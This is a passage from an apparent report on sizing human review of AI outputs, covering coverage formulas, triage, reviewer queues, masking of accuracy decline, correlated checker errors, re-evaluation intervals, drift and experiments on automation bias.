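*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) derives this threshold as part of a wider theory of how much to delegate to AI. In its example, the system is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors and the target is 80% accuracy, so reviewers must check at least 85% of outputs. Checking every output would raise accuracy to only 84%. If the target is above that ceiling, Azevedo advises against delegating the task until the organisation has a better system, better reviewers or a narrower task. This is a precise example of Dietterich's point that some organisations cannot supervise some systems.

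A hypothetical benefits office shows what the formula means for staffing. Its system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 90% of them right, which leaves 100 errors. The office wants 96% of final decisions to be right, so it can tolerate 40 errors and must correct 60. Reviewers who catch 75% of the errors they see must see 80 to correct 60, which means reviewing 800 randomly chosen decisions. At six minutes each, the reviews take 80 hours a day. If one person can review carefully for five hours a day, the office needs 16 reviewers. The table gives the same calculation for other catch rates.

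| Catch rate | Coverage needed | Reviews a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 667 | 67 |
| 75% | 80% | 800 | 80 |
| 65% | 92% | 923 | 92 |
| 60% | 100% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50% | 120% | Impossible | Impossible |

Reviewers who catch 50% of the errors they see would correct only 50 errors even if they checked every decision, and hiring more of them would not change that. Having a second person check the same decisions helps only if that person notices errors the first one missed.

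The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce by overturning correct decisions. If the office's reviewers check everything, catch 75% of the errors and overturn 2% of the correct decisions, they fix 75 errors and create 18. Delivered quality is then 95.7%, just short of the target.

### Triage

Of the 800 random reviews, 720 are of decisions that were already correct. Triage reduces this waste by sending the riskiest cases to reviewers first. Suppose that 90% of the errors fall in 30% of the cases, and that the office can identify those cases. Reviewers then see 90 errors in 300 reviews and correct about 67 of them, which raises delivered quality to nearly 97%. The daily work falls from 80 hours to 30. With triage, the threshold in the formula applies to the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed cases, not to the share of cases reviewed.

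Real systems may not sort their errors nearly so well. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (*READY or Not*, 2026) ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and the researchers calculated what would happen if a clinician reviewed the less confident answers. Their figures imply that the less confident half of the cases contained only 56% to 70% of a system's errors. If errors in the more confident half were evenly spread, the benefits office would still need about 670 reviews a day with a system that matched the best of these, and about 770 with one that matched the worst, which is hardly fewer than with random checking.

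Even imperfect sorting affects how many cases need review, though. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the audits, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, clinicians would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each review threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower bound of its statistical margin was above the target. GLM-5.2, with 10.9% of its cases under review, scored 76.2% but failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. A deployer that sets its coverage from a small pilot could easily accept a system whose score met the target only by chance.

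The researchers assumed, without involving any clinicians, that review would correctly resolve 90% of the cases it received, so no policy could exceed 90% overall. They calculated that the policy for Sonnet 5 would fail if review accuracy fell below 68%, and the policy for GPT-5.4 if it fell below 81%. A deployer can test its own reviewers against these figures.

The signal that selects cases for review can also change when the deployer alters the system's set-up. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, in eight configurations with nearly equal accuracy. A rule that sent every output scoring below 0.99 to a person would have selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. The lowest figure came from a configuration in which the model wrote out its reasoning first, and the procedure may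 have read the score before the model reached its final answer. An office could introduce the same technical fault by editing a prompt, and would then lose nearly all its review without changing its written policy.

Triage therefore needs some random checks of the cases it classes as safe. Otherwise, nobody will notice when errors start to appear among them.

### When cases arrive faster than reviewers can check them

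*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states that, in any review process, the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If the work admitted to review exceeds capacity in the long run, the backlog grows without limit. For example, if the benefits office has 72 hours of reviewer time a day for its 80 hours of work, the backlog grows by 80 cases a day and reaches 20,000 cases, or about 28 days of work, after 250 working days.

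Exactly 80 hours would not be enough either, because cases arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save unused hours for busy periods. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard result from queueing theory in which the average wait contains the factor ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. The factor is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. In this model, the office's cases would wait about six times as long with 84 hours of reviewer time as with 100.

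An overloaded office can slow the system, narrow its use, add reviewers or check less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds it, the deployer must add delay, pause low-priority AI agents or bring in more reviewers. Checking less is not on that list. If the benefits office had only 60 hours of reviewer time, and leaving aside the slack that a queue needs, its choices would be:

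- **Slow the system** to 750 decisions a day. This works for a temporary surge, but otherwise the backlog simply builds up in front of the system.
- **Narrow its use** to 750 suitable decisions a day and give the other 250 to caseworkers, who need time for them too.
- **Add reviewers** for the missing 20 hours.
- **Check less**, with 600 reviews a day. Delivered quality falls to 94.5%, and 55 errors a day get through where the target allows 40.

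Hiring may not keep up for long if volume keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. His argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can use AI to submit more. He accepts that a hospital whose volume follows its own caseload may be able to keep pace.

If nobody decides how much to check, reviewers also tend to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer weighs the harm from a missed error against the delay that each check causes to other cases. As the queue lengthens, delay does more harm, so the reviewer skips more cases and spends less time on the rest. In their numerical example, when risky drafts became more common, the reviewer went from checking any draft with at least an 11% chance of error to checking only those with at least a 33% chance. This can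 happen even if the reviewer is neither lazy nor too trusting. There is some empirical evidence of the same pattern among patent examiners. Naito cites research which found that after promotions cut their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less often valid.

Offices often adopt AI because their manual queue is already overloaded. Whether this helps depends on the total human time per case, including review and fixing the errors that reviewers missed. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a case takes one hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review and has a 15% chance of needing lengthy rework, for an average of 0.85 hours. An office with 100 staff hours and 110 cases a day would have to route at least 61% of them through the AI to keep up. With 120 cases, it could not keep up even if it used AI for all of them. In the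 same example, AI makes the average wait longer if manual work would keep staff busy less than about 76% of the time, because the occasional long repair delays every case behind it.

### Masking

Good review can hide a decline in a system's accuracy. At the benefits office, reviewers with 80% coverage and a 75% catch rate remove 60% of the errors, so any fall in accuracy shows up in the final decisions at 40% of its size. If accuracy drops from 90% to 85%, delivered quality drops from 96% to 94%. If the reviewers then check every case, delivered quality returns to about 96%. A manager who looks only at final decisions would see no problem, although the system now makes 50% more errors and the office has no spare coverage left. If accuracy falls below 84%, even checking every case cannot meet the 96% target.

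Azevedo calls this *masking* and measures it by dividing delivered quality by the system's uncorrected accuracy. He argues that a system's authority, meaning how much it may do and with how little supervision, should depend on the uncorrected figure. This seems clearly right, because if the office reviewed less on the grounds that 96% of final decisions were correct, it would be crediting the system with the reviewers' work. Only 90% would be correct without any review. In his simulations, policies that relied on a single blended figure gave the system 36% too much authority.

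Factories have long had a version of this problem. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a common procedure in which inspectors test a sample from each batch. If the batch fails, they examine every item in it and replace the defective ones. When a supplier gets worse, more batches fail and get a full inspection, so the goods that leave the factory can improve.

To measure uncorrected accuracy, a deployer has to record each output before anyone changes it. Counting corrections is not enough, because reviewers miss some errors. The office's reviewers correct 7.5% of the decisions they check, but 10% are wrong. If the correction rate fell to 5%, the system might have improved to about 93% accuracy, or the reviewers might now be missing half of the errors. To find out which, the office could have a second person carefully recheck a random sample, or plant known errors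 and count how many the reviewers find, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends.

### What Azevedo proved and what he simulated

The coverage threshold and the masking index follow by algebra from stated assumptions, including that every output is either right or wrong and that the catch rate is fixed. Azevedo also proves a theorem about the most information that can pass reliably through a system under review. The theorem applies when the organisation picks each case for review at random, with a fixed probability, and logs the choice. It does not cover policies that adapt to earlier results, though a sensible office would probably want such a policy.

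Two further results are approximations. The first is that each extra bit of complexity in a workflow, roughly one more yes-or-no choice, lowers quality by a fixed amount, about two percentage points in the simulations. The second is an estimate of how long a system can run before somebody must intervene, which is relevant to when it should be re-examined.

Most of Azevedo's tests use a simulator built on the same assumptions as the theory, so they can confirm that the formulas are consistent with the model but not that real offices behave like it. He also applied the theory to a partly real software workflow of 2,400 items that he had reconstructed. He is open about all of this and describes the work as a base theory.

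Azevedo's main worked example of masking probably overstates the effect. The system's true skill is 80%, but the model discounts old records towards zero and so scores it at 67%. Azevedo then reports that reviewers with a 70% catch rate make the system look 35% more competent than it is. If a system is right 80% of the time, full review at that catch rate raises accuracy to 94%, which is 17.5% higher. A deployer should therefore use measured accuracy in the coverage formula instead of the discounted score.

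### Where the assumptions fail

**A fixed catch rate.** People's performance changes over a working day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Lower specificity means more false alarms, so this finding bears more on wrongful corrections than on the catch rate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as falling with the number of cases a person has handled, though its reviewers are simulated.

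If workload does lower the catch rate, an office can't set coverage and catch rate independently. Suppose the benefits office raised its coverage from 80% to 100%, and the extra work tired its reviewers enough to cut their catch rate from 75% to 58%. The office would spend 20 more hours a day on review, and its decisions would be slightly worse. The coverage calculation therefore needs a catch rate measured in experiments at the workload the office plans.

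**Independent errors.** The formula assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch any error, but cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for people. This matters most under triage, which sends reviewers the hard cases. If the catch rate on the office's 300 riskiest cases were 65% instead of 75%, reviewers would correct about 58 errors and miss the target.

The problem is worse when the reviewer is another AI. If two systems err with probabilities a and b, and ρ is now the correlation between their errors, the probability that both err on the same case is

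a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose the benefits office makes only yes-or-no decisions, so the system and its AI checker give the same answer whenever both are wrong. The system errs on 10% of cases, and the checker working alone would err on 25%. If their errors are independent, the checker disagrees with 75% of the system's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, it disagrees with only about 43%, and the office cannot reach its target at any coverage.

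That correlation is realistic. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same true and false claims. On the false claims, the errors in the paired models' written answers had an average correlation of 0.25. They studied fixed claims, and suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's output.

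Choosing a checker from a different model family gives only limited protection against shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the activity it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy matters about as much as how different the two models are. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

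Agreement among several set-ups of one model is even weaker evidence. In Yorke's test, all eight configurations gave the same topic for 908 questions, but the human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of them. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, but an office that skipped review wherever the configurations agreed would not find out whether the coders or the model was right.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, so a payment that arrives a day late counts the same as a wrongful refusal. Suppose 100 of the benefits office's daily decisions are refusals and 10 of them are wrong. If the office wants 99% of refusals to be right, reviewers must correct nine of the ten, which is impossible with a catch rate below 90%. The office could therefore meet its overall target of 96% but miss its target for refusals, in which case it should not let the system refuse anyone.

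Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by letting a deployer set a separate limit on severe failures. A simpler remedy is to apply the coverage formula to each kind of decision separately. The benefits office might then let the system approve claims and leave refusals to caseworkers.

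## How often a deployed system must be re-examined

A deployer measures a system's accuracy on particular cases in a particular month, and the result becomes a less reliable guide over time, although the coverage formula treats accuracy as fixed. How soon the deployer must measure again depends on how fast the system drifts, what an evaluation costs and how much harm an unnoticed fault would do. Small deployers may also see too few cases to notice a fault quickly, however often they check.

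### Why evidence about a system ages

An evaluation can go out of date even if the system does not change. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, describe underwriters who rely on a recommendation engine for ten years and lose the independent judgement it was first tested against. The original comparison no longer applies, and the underwriters would presumably also catch fewer of the engine's errors.

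A model's input data can also shift for more mundane reasons. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. The test kit for LDH, a blood enzyme, changed in March 2023, and over the next 18 months the recorded values gradually moved away from those in the training data. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring caught the shift, which could have affected the risk scores if the model had relied more on LDH.

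Srivastava and Sah argue that an organisation should base its re-certification schedule on the measured rate at which its evidence decays, rather than on calendar convention. They sketch the decay as a smooth exponential curve but say that real decay is often abrupt. The advice seems right, but a deployer can't follow it without an estimate of the rate.

### The cheapest interval between evaluations

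*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) adapts a rule from factory quality control. If an evaluation costs C and the deployer runs one every h weeks, the weekly cost is C / h. Between evaluations, the system's true performance drifts away from the last measurement. The drift rate, q, is the variance this adds each week. The added variance reaches q × h just before the next evaluation and averages q × h / 2 over the interval.

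Uncertainty is costly because the deployer may leave a fault alone or repair something that works. If each unit of variance costs K a week (the loss weight), the part of the weekly cost that depends on the interval is

C / h + K × q × h / 2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C / h² + K × q / 2, equals zero, which gives

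h = √(2C / (K × q))

For example, suppose an evaluation costs $3,000, K is $50,000, and q is 0.005, with performance measured in standard deviations of the scores. The best interval is then √24, or about 4.9 weeks. If the system drifts four times as fast, the interval halves to about 2.4 weeks.

The deployer doesn't need to set the interval very precisely. At 4.9 weeks the total cost is about $1,225 a week, and doubling or halving the interval raises it by only 25%. With an annual review, such as the one in the former US bank guidance, the total would be about $6,560 a week, nearly all of it from drift. With these costs, an annual review would be cheapest only for a system that drifted about 110 times more slowly.

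K is probably the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. It depends on how many cases the system handles, how much damage each failure does and how steeply failures increase as performance falls. A benefits office that counted its own expenses but not the harm to people it wrongly refused would set K too low and evaluate too rarely. The short formula assumes that performance drifts gradually, that repair is unconstrained and that evaluations have little sampling error. With small, noisy samples, the best interval is shorter than the formula gives.

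### Drift in a deployed AI interviewer

Zhang and Esposito estimated q for Zara, an AI agent that interviews job candidates by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They used a nine-part checklist that covered conversation structure, delays and audio quality, among other things, and the researchers averaged the nine parts into an index.

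Differences between reviewers were a large source of apparent change in the scores. Two reviewers scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations apart. The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The raw average stopped improving when the stricter reviewer joined in May, although the adjusted index rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. A manager reading the raw scores would have concluded that five months of engineering had made no improvement.

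A single correction for strictness would not have fixed this, because the reviewer who gave lower index scores also flagged fewer critical failures (2.0% compared with 5.0%). Zhang and Esposito recommend having two people score part of every batch. They extend this advice to AI judges and treat each new version of a judge as a new reviewer.

In weeks when the firm's records showed no new release, the change in the index, adjusted for reviewers, had an estimated standard deviation of 0.086. This makes q, the weekly variance, about 0.0074. If the firm had stopped evaluating, its uncertainty would have reached 0.20 standard deviations after about five weeks. The largest change around any release was the same size, so the firm could no longer have told whether such a change had happened.

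The 95% interval for the five-week estimate runs from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to estimate the rate of drift precisely. The index also moved in a few steps. The largest, 0.34 standard deviations, came around 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release. An unlogged change, an update by the model's supplier or a different mix of candidates could have caused it. After allowing for this step, the researchers found no significant drift between releases. The estimate is therefore only a rough warning about relying on release records, and other deployers shouldn't adopt five weeks as their schedule.

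Because the drift rate is uncertain, so is the interval calculated from it. With the same $3,000 and $50,000, the estimated drift rate gives an interval of four weeks, and the ends of its range give about two and eight weeks. The $3,000 evaluation cost is realistic for micro1, whose reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. Zhang and Esposito had no figure for K and did not calculate a best interval for the firm.

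They also do not claim that evaluation caused the improvement. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to technical tickets, which agrees with the direction of the scores. But the firm evaluated the agent throughout, so there was no unevaluated period or group for comparison.

### Why evaluation depends on repair

Zhang and Esposito also prove that evaluation has no value if the deployer cannot change its repairs in response to the results. If the deployer would do the same thing whatever the result, the system fails equally often with or without the evaluation, and the deployer still bears the cost of running it.

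The value of the information doesn't always rise with repair capacity, however. In one of their examples, exactly one of two components has a fault that costs 10, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and a repair costs 1. If a firm can't repair either component, knowing which is faulty is worth nothing. A firm that can repair only one gains 4 on average by guessing and 9 by knowing, so the information is worth 5. A firm that can repair both gains 8 without the information and 9 with it, so the information is worth only 1.

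Pausing a system counts as a repair here, so a hospital can benefit from evaluating a model even if only the supplier can alter it. The proof leaves out any benefit to others, such as a second hospital that learns of the fault in time to avoid it.

At micro1, findings arrived every two weeks, but production changed only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito think this suggests the firm had less capacity to fix problems than to find them, though bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. If they are right, more frequent evaluation would have helped the firm little.

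### How case volume limits detection

A hospital wants to know if its sepsis alert's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flags, has fallen from 85% to 75%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The standard formula for the number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.85 − 0.75)]²

Noticing the fall takes about 91 confirmed cases, all from after it happened. A hospital with ten confirmed cases a month needs nine months to collect them, and one with a hundred needs less than a month. Noticing a fall to 80% would take about 340 cases, or nearly three years at the smaller hospital.

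More frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If the hospital ran a separate test at the 5% significance level on each month's cases, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. A stricter threshold for each test would lower that chance, but the hospital would then need more cases to detect a real fall in performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for building formal tests into deployment from the start. It cites a study that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

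Outcomes also arrive late. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in which the usual delay ranged from one day to eight weeks. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how such delays affect an alarm that goes off when a classifier's precision falls by more than 5%. The alarm went off quickly when outcomes were immediate, several simulation steps late when they were delayed by a week, and not at all when they were delayed by a month. The last result is less dramatic than it sounds, because a month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps.

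Automation can remove the outcome data altogether. If an AI system reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, there is no second opinion to compare with its own. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the scans the system has called normal. The hospital would have to pay for that work for as long as it used the system.

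### How long a fault stays live

A fault continues to do harm while the deployer collects enough cases to detect it, waits for a review, decides what to do and carries out the repair. The table adds up the time these stages take for the two hospitals, assuming quarterly reviews, two weeks to decide and four weeks to repair. A fault can become detectable at any point between reviews, so the average wait for the next review is half the interval.

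| Stage | Ten sepsis cases a month | A hundred sepsis cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 91 confirmed cases | 40 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Waiting for the next review | 6.5 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| Deciding | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Repairing | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 52.5 weeks | 16.5 weeks |

If both hospitals switched to monthly reviews, the larger one would cut its total by more than a quarter and the smaller one by less than a tenth. If either hospital could safely pause the alert as soon as it decided something was wrong, its patients would not be exposed to the alert during the four weeks of repair.

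Two accounts from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give actual times for some of these stages. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that began sending some requests to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025, at first affecting 0.8% of requests to one model. Users complained early in the month, but their reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. A routine change on 29 August made the bug worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to that model. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platforms and Google Cloud's on 16 September, 42 days after the bug appeared.

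In spring 2026, three changes that worsened the coding tool Claude Code stayed live for 34, 15 and 4 days, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company says users' reports allowed it to find them. The third change, an instruction to write more briefly, had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic could inspect and change its own software, so a hospital that bought a system from someone else might well take longer to find and fix such problems.

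*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A complaints route can therefore speed up detection considerably, as the nurses' reports did at Michigan.

### Field evidence on drift

Kopanitsa followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The study measured each system's area under the curve, which shows how well it ranks patients by risk, and its calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. If calibration is good, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk will have the outcome. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. Each cell gives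 the values before deployment, in the first six months of deployment, and after those six months.

| System | Area under the curve | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

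After six months, the sepsis system's predicted risks were already becoming unreliable, but a review that looked only at the area under the curve would have found almost nothing wrong. Unreliable risks matter because staff receive an alert when a predicted risk passes a threshold. Missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, were more strongly associated with worsening calibration than changes in patient demographics were. That doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline, and all four systems came from one organisation.

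A much larger study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined an algorithm that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to predict which of more than five million patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. The study recalculated the algorithm's scores for past years, including some before its deployment in January 2019, and found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. But precision, the share of flagged patients who died or entered hospital within that time, was 14.3% for the 2020 scores, down from 18.3% for the 2016 scores. The drop corresponded to an estimated 18,288 more false positives.

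Most of that fall in precision occurred because the share of patients who died or entered hospital dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. The algorithm still identified about half of these patients. But the fall matters to a clinic with a fixed number of places on a care programme, because fewer of the patients it selects will need one. There was no sign of the fall in the earlier years of stable results, so a deployer that lengthened its review interval after each good result would have had its longest interval when the pandemic arrived.

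The performance of some models hardly changes over time. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* found minimal evidence of a difference in performance between 2022 and 2023, and retraining had little effect. However, these were research models, and resistance rates had stayed fairly stable. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against treating a well-known finding, that performance degraded in 91% of cases, as an estimate of how many deployed tools will get worse. The figure comes from 128 combinations of models and datasets across several fields.

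### Calendar reviews, triggered reviews and continuous monitoring

A scheduled review happens whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so it can catch slow changes that set off no alarm. It is also a natural time to ask whether anyone still needs the system. The right frequency varies, and a higher frequency is not always better. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several schedules on five years of real records. Without retraining, the model's area under the curve fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Retraining largely prevented the decline, and weekly, fortnightly and monthly schedules worked about equally well, so a hospital could retrain monthly and avoid most of the effort of weekly retraining with very little loss in performance.

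An event-triggered review starts when something changes, such as a scanner, a laboratory method or a model version. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends assessing the effect of each such change and, where necessary, revalidating the system before switching it back on. It also recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, which saves time when a decision is needed. Triggered reviews are efficient because they focus effort where risk has just risen, but the deployer has to know about the event. For example, the largest sudden change in the interviewing agent's performance matched no entry in the firm's release records.

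Deployers that rent a model over the internet are especially exposed to unnoticed changes, because the provider can alter the model without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 such services every hour for more than four months. They sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible next words or word fragments, which usually shift when the model changes. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. None was among the 19 services from OpenAI, and 34 involved models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

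Hourly checks of this kind cost about $0.14 a year per service, against $146 or more for the alternatives that Chauvin and colleagues tested. But only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace provided the probabilities that the checks require. The checks also cannot distinguish an improvement from a fault, or a new model from new hardware, so their best use is to trigger a fuller test.

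*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes an automatic gate for updates that a deployer knows about in advance. The gate blocks a new version until it meets the deployer's own safety and performance standards, which works only if the provider keeps the old version available during testing. A deployer can also keep a fixed set of past cases with known answers and rerun them whenever it suspects a change. Even a small hospital could do this in a day, without waiting for 91 new patients, though rerunning old cases cannot detect a change in the patients themselves.

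Continuous monitoring is most useful for signals that need no outcome data. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic oversees 17 radiology algorithms that run more than 10,000 times a week in total. Automatic alerts report technical failures daily, staff look at trends weekly, and each algorithm has an annual review that includes its users' opinions. The weekly count of runs exposed two failures when it dropped to zero. In one, somebody had changed the description of a type of scan, so those scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change in technical architecture had cut the algorithm off, and Mayo retired it because an alternative was already in use.

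The number of runs does not measure accuracy, and any fixed set of measures misses some problems. When micro1 tested a pre-release version of its interviewer, a reviewer's overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist scores barely moved. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend keeping a general question on a technical form.

Mayo's combination of all three methods is sensible, but a small deployer would still have too few outcomes. A hospital with ten sepsis cases a month could pool its results with nine similar hospitals that use the same model and collect 91 cases in under a month. The pooled results would reveal a fault common to all ten hospitals. But if only one hospital's sensitivity had fallen from 85% to 75%, the pooled figure would fall by one percentage point, and the group would probably miss the decline.

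## Experiments on how well reviewers catch AI errors

In controlled experiments, people have caught between about a fifth and three-quarters of an AI system's errors, depending on who they were and how the system presented its answers. This wide range is a problem for rules that require human oversight, which assume that reviewers catch enough errors, and for the coverage formula, which needs a single figure. Much of the research concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. As *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, people may follow wrong advice or miss a problem that the computer did not flag. Most experiments on advice measure only how often people follow it when it is wrong.

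### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment that produced some of the lowest catch rates. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

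Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

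*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) could separate the two because it recorded each physician's own answer first. 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw the answers and sources of an AI assistant called CORA and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the paper's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 cases. The physicians were right in 48 of those cases before seeing its answer and in only 31 afterwards, a catch rate of 34%. At the benefits office in the coverage example, that rate would raise accuracy from 90% to only about 93%, even if reviewers checked everything.

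The same counts imply that CORA alone would have got 87.5% right, more than the physicians did with its help. They corrected 31 of its errors but gave wrong final answers to 67 questions it had got right, mostly because they stuck to their own mistakes. The questions came from public benchmarks, which the underlying model may have seen in training, so CORA's advantage could be smaller with real patients.

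Results vary considerably between tasks. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points overall, but by 9.6 points among students. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met a strict definition of harm from adopting its error. The paper also introduces the tool, so its developers were testing their own product. Still, pathologists can check a suggestion directly against the slide, which may be why so few readings went wrong.

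### Teachers and public officials

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate grade, randomly labelled as coming from a person or from AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the more than 1,300 participants were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought AI had given it. Only the label differed, so more persuasive wording cannot explain the result. If caseworkers behave the same way, a wrongful refusal from an AI system could be harder to overturn than one from a colleague.

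Field evidence on officials is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which child-protection workers received an algorithm's risk predictions while deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. The workers did not follow the predictions mechanically, and Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. The trial had no planted errors, so it did not measure how often workers catch them, but it did measure harm to real children, which the experiments with written cases could not.

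### When errors are rare

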